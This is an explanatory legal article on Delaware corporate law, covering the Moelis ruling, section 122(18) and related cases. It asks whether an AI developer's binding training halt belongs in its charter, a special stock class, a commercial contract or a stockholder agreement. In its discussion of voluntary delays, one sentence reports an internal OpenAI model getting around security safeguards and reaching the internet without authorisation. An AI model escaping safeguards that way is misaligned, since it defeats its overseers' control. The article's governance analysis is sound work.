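# Charter limits on board authority in Delaware after Moelis and section 122(18), and where to place a binding AI training halt

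## How Delaware divides power between the board, the stockholders and the charter

Delaware corporate law governs companies formed in the US state of Delaware, wherever they do business. Its main statute, the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL), gives a company's board of directors the power to run the company. Only the DGCL itself or the company's charter, the founding document on public file with the state, can make exceptions. This rule affects an AI developer that tries to bind itself to a training halt, a clause requiring it to stop, or not to start, specified AI training when a stated condition is met. A halt takes a business decision away from the directors, so whether it is enforceable can depend on which document contains it.

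### Who decides, and under which documents

A corporation is an artificial person that can own property, sign contracts and sue. But humans have to make its decisions, and Delaware law splits those decisions between directors and stockholders.

The board consists of one or more directors, who normally act by majority vote. Officers such as the chief executive handle the daily work under the board's direction. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, the board generally has the power and the duty to make business decisions. Directors owe the company and its stockholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty, and courts defer to the business judgment of directors who meet those duties. For an AI developer, business decisions include whether to start a training run, how large to make it and when to end it.

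Stockholders own the shares but do not run the business, according to the open law casebook on the H2O platform. Their power is mostly over who sits on the board. They elect the directors, and under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove any director, with or without cause. Where directors serve staggered terms, the stockholders need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. If holders of 60% of the shares dislike a training run, they cannot order the company to stop it, but they can replace the directors with people who will.

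Three kinds of document can constrain these people. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, has to state the company's name, its purpose and the stock it may issue, and it may contain much more. (The "OpenAI Charter" is a separate policy statement.) The bylaws set internal rules on matters such as meetings, officers and the number of directors. A side contract is any agreement outside the charter and bylaws in which the company limits what it may do.

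A side contract between a company and one or more of its stockholders is called a stockholder agreement, and it can tightly restrict the board's decisions. N-able, which SolarWinds spun off in 2021, signed one with the private equity firms Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo. As long as the two firms together held at least 30% of the stock, N-able needed their written consent to hire or fire a chief executive, borrow more than $300 million, or change the size of its board. A right to consent before the board or company may take a specified action is called a pre-approval right.

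| Document | Who adopts it | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The incorporator who files it; for later changes, the board and then the stockholders | Delaware law |
| Bylaws | The stockholders, and also the board if the charter gives it that power | Delaware law and the charter |
| Side contract | The company, acting through its board or officers, and the other party | Delaware law and the charter |

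The DGCL has no equally plain rule for a clash between a bylaw and a side contract.

The charter has a high rank and a demanding amendment procedure. H2O's *DGCL Sec. 242* explains that only the board can start an amendment and that the holders of a majority of the outstanding shares must then approve it, so neither side can change the charter without the other. The same page adds that a charter is not a "forever" contract, because the two acting together can rewrite any part of it. In *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc*, a decision on the N-able agreement, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) compared issuing a charter to enacting a statute and stressed that charters are publicly filed, so anyone can look up what a company's charter permits and forbids. A side contract needs no state filing or stockholder vote, and its parties can usually amend it between themselves.

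Two courts interpret these rules when people disagree. The Court of Chancery is a trial court whose judges hear corporate disputes without a jury. The Delaware Supreme Court hears the appeals, and its rulings bind the Court of Chancery. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026), for example, the parties had asked the Court of Chancery to approve a settlement over a stockholder agreement. They agreed to wait for the Supreme Court's ruling in the Moelis litigation, a dispute over contractual limits on the directors of Moelis & Company. In January 2026, the Supreme Court reversed Laster's Moelis decision, and in June Laster approved the settlement under the Supreme Court's new test. The state legislature can also change the rules for later cases by amending the DGCL, as it did in 2024 when it added section 122(18), which lets companies make governance promises to their stockholders.

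### The words of sections 141(a) and 102(b)(1)

Section 141(a) gives the board its power. It provides that the "business and affairs" of every Delaware corporation "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors ..." (the DGCL) or in the company's "certificate of incorporation" (the charter). It makes no exception for bylaws or contracts.

Section 141(a) also covers charters that move power away from the board. The board's powers and duties then pass to "such person or persons" as the charter names, but only to the extent that the charter provides. Because duties pass along with powers, whoever takes over part of the board's job can also take on the obligations attached to it.

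Section 102(b)(1) of the *General Corporation Law* lets a company include in its charter "any provision for the management of the business" and any provision "creating, defining, limiting and regulating the powers of" the company, its directors and its stockholders. These provisions are allowed only if they "are not contrary to the laws of this State".

Section 141(a) has the board manage the corporation by default, and section 102(b)(1) lets the charter change that default within the bounds of Delaware law. A sentence forbidding training runs above a certain size can be one of the exceptions that section 141(a) allows if it is in the charter, but in a board-approved policy the same sentence only records what the directors currently intend.

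### A board free to manage is free to resume training

Directors who adopt a policy against risky training can ordinarily repeal it by the same majority at their next meeting. They may have good reasons to, for example if a rival has pulled ahead or the evidence of danger looks weaker than it did. But the directors judge those reasons themselves, which makes the policy hard for others to rely on.

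In 2026, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped a commitment from its safety policy. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* quotes it as "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could do catastrophic harm until adequate safeguards were in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed it on the ground that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who described the alternative the company had rejected as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Under the policy's amendment rule, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust,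 a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance. The rule does not require a stockholder vote.

The value of the old promise is debatable. Williams and Freund point out that it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. They had thought a pause unlikely anyway, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. The new version kept some narrower commitments. For instance, Anthropic will delay development if it has clear evidence that it leads the field in highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. Since Anthropic assesses both the lead and the argument, an outsider would have trouble proving a breach.

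Four more versions of the policy took effect between April and 8 July 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) own list. Some of the changes were small, and one gave the Trust more say over outside reviews, so frequent revision does not necessarily weaken the policy. But if the policy had been a charter clause, each revision would have needed a stockholder vote.

The same freedom allows a company to stop when nothing obliges it to. Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model from November 2026 until at least January 2027, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model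 got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. Neither account mentions a charter clause, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), presents his company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. These delays are decent evidence that developers will sometimes stop voluntarily, but they don't show what happens when the directors want to start again and someone else objects, which is the case a binding halt exists for.

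### A worked example

A hypothetical Delaware AI developer has 100 million voting shares. The founders hold 35 million, outside investors 45 million and employees 19 million. The remaining 1 million belong to a safety trust that the founders set up to look after the company's safety commitments.

The developer wants a clause that forbids starting or continuing any training run above a stated amount of compute (the total calculation a run uses) while an adverse finding by a named evaluator stands. The evaluator is an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An adverse finding is a report that the developer's latest model has such an ability and that the safeguards are inadequate. It stands until the evaluator withdraws it.

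With one vote per share, a majority means more than 50 million shares. No group has that alone, but any two of the three large groups do:

- founders and investors: 80 million
- investors and employees: 64 million
- founders and employees: 54 million

The trust's votes don't change the outcome for any of these totals. They also can't give any single group a majority, since even the investors would reach only 46 million with them. The trust therefore matters only when a group splits its vote. For example, the founders plus 15 million employee shares come to exactly 50 million, one share short of a majority, so the trust could decide the result.

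So the holder with the strongest interest in the halt has almost no say as an ordinary stockholder, while two large groups that no longer want the halt can normally replace the entire board. Any protection from the clause must therefore come from its legal form, and the developer could put the clause in any of three places.

A halt clause in the charter directly limits the company and its directors, and is on public file. If the company already exists, the board must propose the clause and the holders of more than 50 million shares must approve it. Relying on the evaluator's finding is not an obstacle in itself, because Section 102(d) of the DGCL lets most charter provisions depend on outside facts, including a determination by "any person or body", as long as the charter clearly states how those facts affect the provision.

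**A special class of stock created by the charter.** The charter would turn the trust's 1 million shares into a separate class with powers that the other 99 million lack, so the trust's influence would no longer depend on its 1% of the vote. Those powers could include refusing consent to a large training run while the adverse finding stands, and electing a director. Section 141(d) allows a charter to give a class its own directors, and to give those directors more votes than the others. Only the holders of that class could remove such a director without cause.

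In a **side contract**, the company would promise the trust, the evaluator or an investor that it will observe the halt. This is the quickest route because the board can agree to it without asking the stockholders. It is also the one route that section 141(a) does not list among its exceptions. The Court of Chancery relied on that omission in 2024 when it struck down many of the contractual limits on Moelis & Company's board.

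## The 2024 Moelis ruling against contractual limits on directors

Ken Moelis founded the investment bank Moelis & Company in 2007 and took it public in 2014 through a new holding company. On 15 April, the day before its shares began trading, the holding company signed a stockholder agreement with him and three entities he controlled. The agreement let him keep control even if he later sold most of his shares.

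Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, held that much of the agreement violated section 141(a) because it restricted the board and was not in the charter. Section 122(18) and a 2026 reversal have since reduced the reach of this February 2024 Court of Chancery ruling. *Stockholders Agreements* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, reports that the reversal rested on procedural grounds. Laster later noted in the Goosehead case that the Supreme Court had declined to decide whether the agreement violated section 141(a). The 2024 reasoning can therefore still matter for a contract that section 122(18) does not cover.

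### What the agreement required

The agreement gave Ken Moelis eighteen pre-approval rights, which covered most of a board's work. Without his prior written approval, the directors could not approve, among other things:

- borrowing more than $20 million
- investing more than $20 million, or entering a new line of business that required such an investment
- issuing shares that carried 3% or more of the votes, or any preferred stock
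- appointing or removing a senior officer
- the annual budget, a dividend, a merger or a material contract
- amending the charter or bylaws, or even renaming the company

They could not approve a plan for any of these steps either.

Other terms governed who sat on the board. The board could have no more than eleven members unless Ken Moelis agreed to a different number, and he could name candidates for a majority of the seats. The company had to nominate his candidates, recommend them to the stockholders and make reasonable efforts to get them onto the board. If one of them left, the company had to fill the seat with someone else he chose. Every board committee had to include his designees in proportion to their share of the full board.

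Ken Moelis kept the pre-approval rights as long as he held about 4.5 million shares and at least a 5% stake, and met personal conditions such as having no serious criminal conviction. Right after the public offering he controlled 96.8% of the votes, so he could have replaced any board that defied him. The agreement mattered more once he fell below half of the votes in February 2021. By the time of the ruling he had 40.4% of the votes and about 6.5% of the equity. He had given up his right to a board majority in 2021, 2022 and 2023 so that the company could meet stock exchange rules, but he kept the pre-approval rights. The directors could not end the agreement themselves, and they needed his approval to dismiss him as chief executive.

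A firefighters' pension fund that had bought shares in November 2014 sued in March 2023. It asked the court to declare the terms invalid on their face, so it had to show that they could not operate lawfully in any circumstances. The two sides agreed on the facts, so the court could rule without a trial. Eleven days before its ruling, the court had rejected the company's argument that the fund had waited too long to sue, and the Supreme Court later reversed on that point.

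### Step one: internal governance or ordinary commerce

Taken literally, section 141(a) would threaten many ordinary contracts, because it makes no exception for them and almost any contract restricts what a board can do next. For example, a company that has promised to buy all its electricity from one supplier cannot buy it from another.

Laster reviewed decades of cases and found that every successful challenge had involved a corporation's internal affairs, meaning how directors, officers and stockholders divide power among themselves. No decision had struck down a term in an ordinary commercial agreement. None of the earlier cases had expressly stated this distinction, but Laster inferred it from them and made it the first step of the test. If a term is not part of an internal governance arrangement, the section 141(a) inquiry ends at that step.

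Seven factors help to place a contract on one side or the other.

| Factor | Typical commercial contract | The Moelis agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The company's general power to make contracts | The DGCL section on stockholder agreements |
| Other party | A supplier, customer or lender | The founder, who was also chief executive and chairman |
| Subject of the terms | Goods, services or money | How the board may authorise the company to act |
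| Underlying exchange | Easy to identify | None evident |
| Purpose of the restrictions | To protect that exchange | To give the founder control |
| Usual remedy for breach | Damages | A court order to act or to refrain from acting |
| Duration | Limited, or the company can end it | Indefinite, and the board could not end it |

No factor is essential, and each is a matter of degree. The remedy matters because a company can break its promise if it only has to pay damages, whereas a court order prevents the breach.

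The Moelis agreement counted as a governance arrangement on all seven factors. Merger agreements are harder to classify because they set the terms of a sale between two companies but can also restrict the directors of the company being sold, for example by barring them from talking to rival bidders. Laster accepted that the decisions applying section 141(a) to such terms remained open to dispute.

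### Step two: the Abercrombie test and its limits

A governance term can still be valid, depending on how much it restricts the directors. The court decides this in the second step, using the test from *Abercrombie v. Davies*, a 1956 Court of Chancery decision.

Six stockholders in that case had chosen eight directors, who made up a majority of the board, and wanted them to vote as a block. If seven of the eight agreed, all eight would vote that way. If seven could not agree, an arbitrator would decide. One of the stockholders, Ralph Davies, was himself a director and promised to vote as the arrangement required. The other five, all corporations, promised to use their best efforts to make their directors comply and to help remove any director who refused.

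The court struck down both kinds of promise. Davies had signed away his own judgment as a director. The others could legally vote as they liked, but they were under heavy pressure to obey because they could be removed immediately. The judge held that courts could not uphold agreements that largely relieve directors of "their duty to use their own best judgment" in managing the company. An agreement also fails if it "tends to limit in a substantial way the freedom of director decisions" on management policy. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed on other grounds but adopted the test in later cases.

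*Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998) shows that a limit can fail even if it is narrow and temporary. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Mentor Graphics was trying to take over Quickturn with an offer for its shares and a campaign to replace its directors. Quickturn's board responded by changing its stockholder rights plan, a defence that makes a hostile takeover extremely expensive. The change barred newly elected directors from cancelling the plan for six months if the purpose was to allow a deal with Mentor. The Delaware Supreme Court held the delay invalid. The delay restricted the new directors only on a possible sale of the company, but that was an important decision, and nothing in Quickturn's charter authorised the restriction.

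In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), by contrast, the Supreme Court rejected a stockholder's claim that the board had given up its power to supervise the chief executive. His contract allowed him to leave with benefits of up to $20 million if he decided in good faith that the board had unreasonably interfered with his management. The court observed that a board that decides to make bricks is less free to make bottles. Directors use their authority when they commit resources to one plan, even though doing so always closes off others. The payment might have made the directors reluctant to confront the chief executive, but they could still do so.

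The size of the payment can change that result. In *Politan v. Masimo* (2023), a chief executive could collect severance worth as much as $1 billion if two directors, a third of the board, no longer served. The Court of Chancery found it plausible that such a large payment prevented the board from nominating new directors, and allowed the claim to proceed.

Directors can also give up too much authority by agreeing in advance to accept an outsider's decision. In *Field v. Carlisle* (1949), a board agreed to exchange new stock for another party's shares at a ratio an appraiser would set, within upper and lower limits fixed by the directors. The court still held the arrangement invalid because the directors had bound the company before seeing the appraisal. The Court of Chancery later applied the same reasoning to mergers in which someone other than the board would set the price. The legislature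 has since changed the rules on stock issues and mergers to allow prices that depend on outside facts, including another person's determination.

### Which Moelis terms fell and which survived

Together, the eighteen pre-approval rights let the directors run the company only as far as Ken Moelis permitted. The court assessed them as a group and left open whether a smaller set could be valid.

The company replied that Ken Moelis held only a veto and had never used it. Laster answered that directors who know someone can block a proposal may never make it, and he treated ten years without a recorded refusal as strong evidence of that effect. The inference is debatable, since ten years of agreement would look much the same, but the ruling did not depend on it. Moelis needed the rights only when he and the board disagreed, and the rights then stopped the board from acting on its own judgment,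 so he could never enforce them lawfully.

The same argument defeated four of the terms on the board and its committees:

- The duty to recommend his candidates fell because directors must give stockholders their honest opinion. They cannot promise to endorse people they may come to consider unsuitable.
- The duty to fill vacancies with his choices fell because the charter gave that decision to the remaining directors.
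- The cap of eleven directors fell even though the charter contained the same cap. If the company later amended its charter to allow a larger board, the contract would still have prevented the directors from using that power.
- The rule on committees fell because the DGCL lets the board decide who sits on them. This term violated section 141(c) as well as section 141(a).

The court let three terms stand. Ken Moelis could name candidates, since naming them did not oblige the board to support them. The company could promise to nominate them because stockholders can also make nominations, so the board was not giving up an exclusive power. The promise to make reasonable efforts to get them elected could cover routine help, such as printing their names on the voting card. The court left open a later challenge if the company used any of these terms unlawfully.

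### "A contract is a contract"

The company's best argument was that a court had no principled way to strike down the Moelis agreement under section 141(a) without threatening thousands of other contracts. Supply contracts also restrict boards, as do loan agreements, which often treat paying a dividend as a default even though dividends are a board decision.

The earlier decision in *Sample v. Morgan* (2007) gave this argument some support. A company had promised the buyer of a large block of its stock not to issue new shares for five years without the buyer's consent. The Court of Chancery rejected a section 141(a) challenge to the promise. It reasoned that a board that signs a contract is exercising its power to manage. If the contract harms the company, stockholders can argue that the directors breached their fiduciary duties.

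Laster compared the company's argument to the puzzle about a heap of wheat, in which no single grain turns a few grains into a heap, but people can still tell a heap from a grain. Courts likewise decide cases by comparing them with clear examples, and the Moelis agreement was about as clear an example of a governance arrangement as anyone could design. The promise in *Sample*, by contrast, protected a buyer's investment, so the court could treat it as commercial. Laster also objected that if courts tested contracts only for breaches of fiduciary duty, they would no longer ask whether the board had the legal power to agree to the restriction, a separate question that Delaware courts had asked for decades.

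This answer works well for the Moelis agreement, but it helps less with contracts that are less clearly about governance. The seven factors have no fixed weights, so a lawyer drafting an agreement that is commercial on four of them and governance-related on three could not be confident how a court would classify it. The objection therefore has some force as a complaint about predictability, but it does not show that the distinction is impossible to draw.

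The company also appealed to market practice. Many companies had similar stockholder agreements, and Delaware courts had decided cases involving them without objecting. Laster replied that nobody in those cases had challenged the terms, and that common practice cannot override a statute. Companies with such agreements were also still a small share of the whole market. Ken Moelis could lawfully have put most of what he wanted into the charter instead. Even in 2024, the board could have issued him a single preferred share with special rights, a "golden share", and the document creating it would have become part of the charter.

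Putting the limits in the charter matters because the charter is filed publicly, so investors, courts and legislators can see which powers the board has lost. Laster invited the legislature to clarify what stockholder agreements could do, and it responded within months by enacting section 122(18).

### Testing one veto at a time in Wagner

The Moelis ruling did not settle whether a single pre-approval right could violate section 141(a). Laster (2024) considered that question three months later in *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc.* (May 2024).

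BRP was an insurance business whose co-founder, Lowry Baldwin, controlled twelve pre-approval rights. The rights lasted as long as the pre-offering owners held at least 10% of the stock. Those owners held about 70% of the votes after the company went public in 2019 and 23% when the suit began. The plaintiff challenged three of the rights, which covered decisions about senior officers, changes to the charter, and large transactions. Under the first, the board could not replace the chief executive, who was Baldwin's son, without Baldwin's approval.

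As originally written, all three rights violated section 141(a). The right over officers also violated section 142 of the DGCL, and the right over charter changes also violated section 242, which sets the amendment procedure. Laster added that a similar restriction on large transactions could well be valid in a commercial agreement.

After the suit began, Baldwin had agreed to consent to any action that all eight independent directors approved at a meeting they all attended, so a single absence would leave his veto in place. The court nevertheless held that this change cured the section 141(a) problem, because the independent directors could now approve an action on its merits and the remaining restriction was procedural. The change did not cure the violations of sections 142 and 242.

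Laster reached largely the same results on N-able's agreement that July. The Supreme Court reversed the Wagner ruling in May 2026. *Stockholders Agreement Challenge Ends Like Moelis* (2026) reports that the plaintiff had conceded on appeal that the 2026 Moelis decision barred her facial challenges.

### A halt promised to the safety trust

The AI developer in the worked example could have made its training halt a promise to the safety trust, with no end date and no payment from the trust in return.

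Most of the factors at the first step point towards governance. The trust is a stockholder, there is no underlying exchange, and the company cannot end the promise. The trust would also want a court order to stop the training run, because damages would be hard to calculate and would not serve its purpose.

The 2024 ruling treated terms that forbid directors to take particular actions, or make them wait for someone else's determination, as signs of a governance arrangement. The halt does both, which weakens the reply the trust could make, that the halt concerns an operating decision and does not affect who runs the company.

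The second step is a closer question. The halt covers one subject and applies only while a finding stands, so it restricts the board far less than the eighteen rights in Moelis. Still, the courts in *Quickturn* and *Wagner* struck down limits on a single subject, and few decisions matter more to an AI developer than whether to train its next large model.

The evaluator's role makes the promise more vulnerable because, as in *Field*, the directors would have bound the company to an outsider's conclusion before seeing it. The trust could respond that *Field* concerned the price of new stock, which the law specifically required directors to determine, and that the DGCL has no special rule about training runs. A court following the 2024 ruling would still probably have struck down the halt.

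Changing "the board shall not" to "the company shall not" would probably not have saved the restriction. Laster held that a promise by the company can also fail if it concerns a matter that requires a board decision. This might leave room to restrict routine training runs that officers approve, but the largest runs are more likely to go to the board.

The developer could instead promise to pay the trust if it trains while a finding stands. Under *Grimes*, a payment the company can afford leaves the directors free to choose. But if a run costs $1 billion, a $20 million payment adds only 2%, and directors who want to train will probably pay it. A payment large enough to stop them would look more like the one in *Politan*. The developer would have to find an amount that deters the directors without taking away their choice, and there might not be one.

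*Wagner* suggests a stronger design, in which the promise lets the independent directors lift the halt by unanimous vote. Any one of them who still supported the halt could keep it in place. The promise would have a reasonable chance of surviving a section 141(a) challenge, because the independent directors could still approve training on its merits. However, the holders of more than 50 million shares could normally replace a director who refused to lift the halt.

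### A halt in a cloud-computing or insurance contract

The developer could also accept a halt as part of a business deal. Suppose it rents computing power for three years, and the cloud provider worries about its liability if a dangerous model is trained in its data centres. The developer agrees not to use the provider's machines for a training run above the compute limit while an adverse finding stands. If it breaks the promise, the provider can suspend service and claim damages.

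This contract would probably pass at the first step. The provider is an outside supplier, the exchange is obvious, and the halt protects the provider's side of it. The contract also ends after three years. A court would then not reach the Abercrombie test, even if the halt were worded identically to the one in the promise to the trust.

An insurer could do something similar by covering harm from the developer's models only while the developer observes the halt. The directors could still decide to train, but the company would lose its coverage.

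Calling a contract commercial would not protect every such term. In a 1997 case involving Bally's Grand, a company had given a management firm "uninterrupted control" of its only asset, a casino. The board could end the contract only with a lawyer's opinion that its fiduciary duties required it to do so. The Court of Chancery allowed a section 141(a) challenge to proceed. A cloud contract that banned the developer from large training runs anywhere, had no end date and let the safety trust obtain a court order would invite the same challenge.

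The more closely the halt follows the provider's own business interest, the less likely it is to violate section 141(a), but the less training it prevents. A developer that wants to resume training can pay damages, wait for the contract to expire, or move the run to a provider that doesn't require such a promise.

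## What section 122(18) lets a company promise its stockholders

The safety trust in the worked example has no cloud service or insurance to offer the developer, but it owns stock. It could therefore rely on section 122(18), which lets a company make its stockholders the kind of promises the Court of Chancery struck down in its 2024 Moelis ruling.

Section 122(18) became law through the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, which the governor approved on 17 July 2024. Courts can use the bill's synopsis, an official explanation, as evidence of what the legislature intended.

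### "Notwithstanding § 141(a)"

Section 122 lists powers that every Delaware company has, such as suing, owning property and making contracts. Paragraph 18 begins "Notwithstanding § 141(a) of this title", so a contract that fits the paragraph is not invalid merely because it restricts the directors. A court no longer has to decide whether the contract concerns governance or commerce, or how much freedom it leaves the board. The synopsis describes this as a "bright-line authorization" and as a departure from the Moelis ruling.

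The developer does not need a stockholder vote or a charter provision to use this power. The act also amended the start of section 122 to give companies the listed powers "whether or not so provided in the certificate of incorporation". A charter can still remove the power, completely or for particular types of contract, and a promise that contradicts the charter is unenforceable against the company. According to the synopsis, a charter that only repeats the general rule of section 141(a) does not remove the power.

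The section took effect on 1 August 2024 and also covers contracts that companies signed earlier. It does not apply to lawsuits filed on or before that date, so the Moelis, Wagner and N-able cases remained under the old law. If the developer promised the trust a halt in 2022 and an investor first sues over it in 2027, section 122(18) applies.

### Who can receive the promise

The other party must be a current or prospective stockholder, or a beneficial owner of stock, such as someone who holds shares through a broker. It must also contract "in its or their capacity as such". The section sets no minimum holding, so the trust's 1 million shares are enough. The capacity requirement is harder to apply because the section does not define it, and a stockholder can also deal with a company in other roles, such as landlord.

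Vice Chancellor Cook considered that requirement in *Masimo Corporation v. Kiani* (April 2026). *Takeaways From 1st Del. Ruling Applying Moelis Amendments* (Blanchard, Barillare and McNally, 2026) describes it as the first Delaware decision to apply the 2024 amendments. The case concerned the employment agreement of Joe Kiani, Masimo's founder and long-time chief executive. The agreement's severance terms had already led to the 2023 Politan ruling.

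In 2024 the stockholders voted Kiani off the board. He resigned as chief executive and sued in California for a payment that included $35 million and stock worth about 5% of the company. Masimo then sued him in Delaware to invalidate the agreement. Kiani asked the Delaware court to dismiss that suit because the agreement required disputes to go to a California court. Masimo answered that section 122(18) could not support the California clause because Kiani had signed as an employee, not a stockholder.

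Cook considered the document's terms rather than just its title. Kiani could resign and collect the payment if he stopped being chairman, or if more than a third of the board changed within two years. The board needed a three-quarters vote to dismiss him for cause. Cook concluded that Kiani had contracted at least partly as the company's controller, and partly as a prospective stockholder because the agreement promised him shares. Cook also applied the seven factors from the 2024 Moelis ruling and found that several indicated a governance agreement. Those factors had counted against Ken Moelis's agreement, but under section 122(18) they can help a contract qualify for protection.

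Masimo hurt its case by comparing the agreement to a poison pill, or stockholder rights plan, in its complaint. Ervine (2026), in *Delaware Chancery Decision Finds CEO Employment Agreement was a Stockholder Agreement*, relays the law firm Fenwick's warning that companies should be careful how they describe agreements on control, because an opponent may quote them later.

The ruling helps the trust, but it is narrow. Cook accepted the company's allegations for an early motion, decided only whether the California clause was valid, and declined to define the full meaning of "capacity as such". Still, a trust that holds shares to protect the company's safety commitments, and receives a right over the company's decisions, looks much like a stockholder contracting in its capacity as a stockholder. The agreement should state that the trust is contracting in that capacity.

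The evaluator is in a weaker position because it owns no stock and has no plans to buy any, so a promise made only to the evaluator falls outside section 122(18). The developer could sell it one share or grant it an option to buy one. Laster's *What Do You See In Section 122(18)?* treats the recipient of an option as a prospective stockholder. But a court could regard a single share bought for this purpose as a formality. It is simpler to make the promise to the trust and have the evaluator's finding trigger it, which doesn't require the evaluator to be a party.

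A safety organisation that doesn't want stock would have to rely on the company's ordinary power to make contracts under section 122(13). According to the synopsis, companies can still use that power to make the same kinds of promises to people who are not contracting as stockholders. However, section 122(13) lacks the words "notwithstanding § 141(a)". The organisation would therefore want a contract that a court would class as commercial under the 2024 ruling, like the cloud provider's. Otherwise it would have to persuade the court that the ruling was wrong.

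### What the company must get in return

The company must make the promise "in exchange for such minimum consideration as determined by the board of directors". Consideration is whatever one party gives for the other's promise. In the earlier version of the example, the trust gave nothing in return for the halt promise, so the promise would not qualify.

The consideration requirement is easy to meet. Section 122(18) allows consideration to consist of inducing a stockholder to act or refrain from acting, so the trust could agree not to sell its shares for five years. It could also buy some new shares. The consideration would be even clearer if an investor put in $500 million on condition that the developer accept a halt.

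Zeberkiewicz (2024), in *2024 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*, writes that the board need not set a figure for what the company receives, as long as the directors approve an agreement that clearly gives it something. He helped draft the amendments, so he knows what the drafters wanted, but a court does not have to agree with him. The synopsis refers to the board approving a minimum amount, so a cautious developer would have its directors record what the company is receiving and why they consider it sufficient.

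The requirement is mainly meant to exclude arrangements in which the company doesn't bargain for anything. Zeberkiewicz's examples are stockholder rights plans, like the one in *Quickturn*, and bylaws that stockholders adopt. According to the synopsis, the new section would not have changed the result in *Quickturn* or in *CA v. AFSCME* (2008), where the Delaware Supreme Court held that a proposed bylaw would violate section 141(a) if the stockholders adopted it.

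Section 122(18) would therefore not authorize a stockholder-proposed bylaw that imposed the training halt. Even if the founders and investors cast all 80 million of their votes for the bylaw, it would still have to satisfy section 141(a). The same restriction might be valid in a contract between the company and a stockholder who owned only one share.

Laster criticised this distinction in *The Apotheosis Of A Footnote*. He traced it to a footnote in an article by practising lawyers and pointed out that no court had adopted it. His Moelis ruling had grouped bylaws with governance agreements and separated both from commercial contracts. He accepted that if his own dividing line was new, so was theirs. The bylaw example gives his criticism some support, because a bylaw needs broad stockholder backing and a contract needs none. The drafters' best answer is that a contracting stockholder has given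 something up in reliance on the promise, so it would be unfair to let the company keep the benefit and escape the restriction.

### Three kinds of promise

Under section 122(18), a company may agree to restrict or prohibit its own actions, to require someone's consent before it acts, and to covenant (formally promise) that the company or other people will take or refrain from an action. The section does not rule out agreeing to other things.

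| Kind of promise | How a halt might use it | A difficulty for the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The company will not start or continue a run above the compute limit while an adverse finding stands | The parties may disagree about whether a run exceeds the limit |
| Consent | While a finding stands, the company needs the trust's consent for such a run | The trust has to judge each request, possibly under pressure |
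| Covenant | The company will shut down a current run within two days of a finding | Someone at the company has to carry out the shutdown |

The first form suits a halt best because the company can usually comply by doing nothing. Zeberkiewicz notes that a contract under section 122(18), unlike a charter provision, may not let a stockholder bring about corporate action without a further step by the board or someone else. This seriously limits a promise to complete a merger but matters much less for a promise not to train.

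The consent can come from "one or more persons or bodies". The section mentions directors and stockholders only as examples, so the contract could require the evaluator's consent. That answers most of the concern raised by *Field v. Carlisle*, where a board had agreed in advance to accept an appraiser's figure. If the company can let an outsider refuse consent, it should also be able to let an outsider's finding trigger the halt.

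Letting the evaluator shut down the developer's machines itself would be riskier. The 2024 act also amended section 122(5), which covers the appointment of officers and agents. Contracts that let an officer or agent act for the company remain subject to section 141(a), and a court might see an evaluator with control of the machines as an agent. Cook held in Masimo that one contract can fall under both provisions, but left open how they interact on other questions. The arrangement would be legally safer if the evaluator could only refuse consent and the company's staff had to shut down the machines.

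#### Promises about what other people will do

The company can promise that its directors will not approve a training run during a halt. If they approve one anyway, only the company is liable. According to the synopsis, the section does not authorise contracts that bind directors as parties or penalise them for their decisions. *Abercrombie* still governs those contracts, so Ralph Davies's promise to vote as his group decided would be no more enforceable today.

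The trust might also want the developer to promise to move the halt into its charter. The stockholders would have to approve that change, and the company cannot guarantee that they will. If they refused, the synopsis indicates that a court could not order the company to amend the charter.

It is also unclear how far a contract can control what directors tell stockholders before such a vote. Before the bill passed, Laster warned in *After Section 122(18), What Happens To The Merger Recommendation* that it would create uncertainty about whether a contract could require directors to recommend a merger. A promise to recommend a charter halt would raise a similar question, because the directors might no longer believe in the halt when the vote comes.

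Laster observed in *What Do You See In Section 122(18)?* that the section, read literally, lets a company covenant that its stockholders will act or refrain from acting, even if they have not signed the contract. The developer could then commit the founders, without asking them, to vote all their shares against weakening the halt. Laster did not endorse this result and thought a stockholder would normally have to be a party. Under the synopsis, remedies are available only against the company, which supports his view. A trust that wants to bind the founders should therefore get their signatures.

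The case that prompted Laster's remarks involved a 15% stockholder who had given up the right to inspect company records. A charter cannot abolish that right, and section 122(18) bans contract terms that a charter could not contain. But the ban protects only the company, so it does not clearly invalidate a stockholder's waiver. The trust should refuse to sign such a waiver, because it may need the records to find out whether the developer is honouring the halt.

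### Remedies and the choice of court

Under the section's last sentence, a company that breaks its promise is subject to the remedies available under the law that governs the contract. The parties can choose that law, although the synopsis adds that Delaware law still applies where legal principles require it. *Delaware Amendments* (2024) reports that Jim An, a lecturer at Stanford Law School, questioned whether stockholders could get a court order enforcing these contracts.

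The parties can also agree to resolve disputes outside Delaware or in arbitration. Under section 115 of the DGCL, a charter or bylaw cannot stop Delaware's courts from hearing claims that directors, officers or stockholders have breached their duties, but section 122(18) exempts stockholder agreements from that rule.
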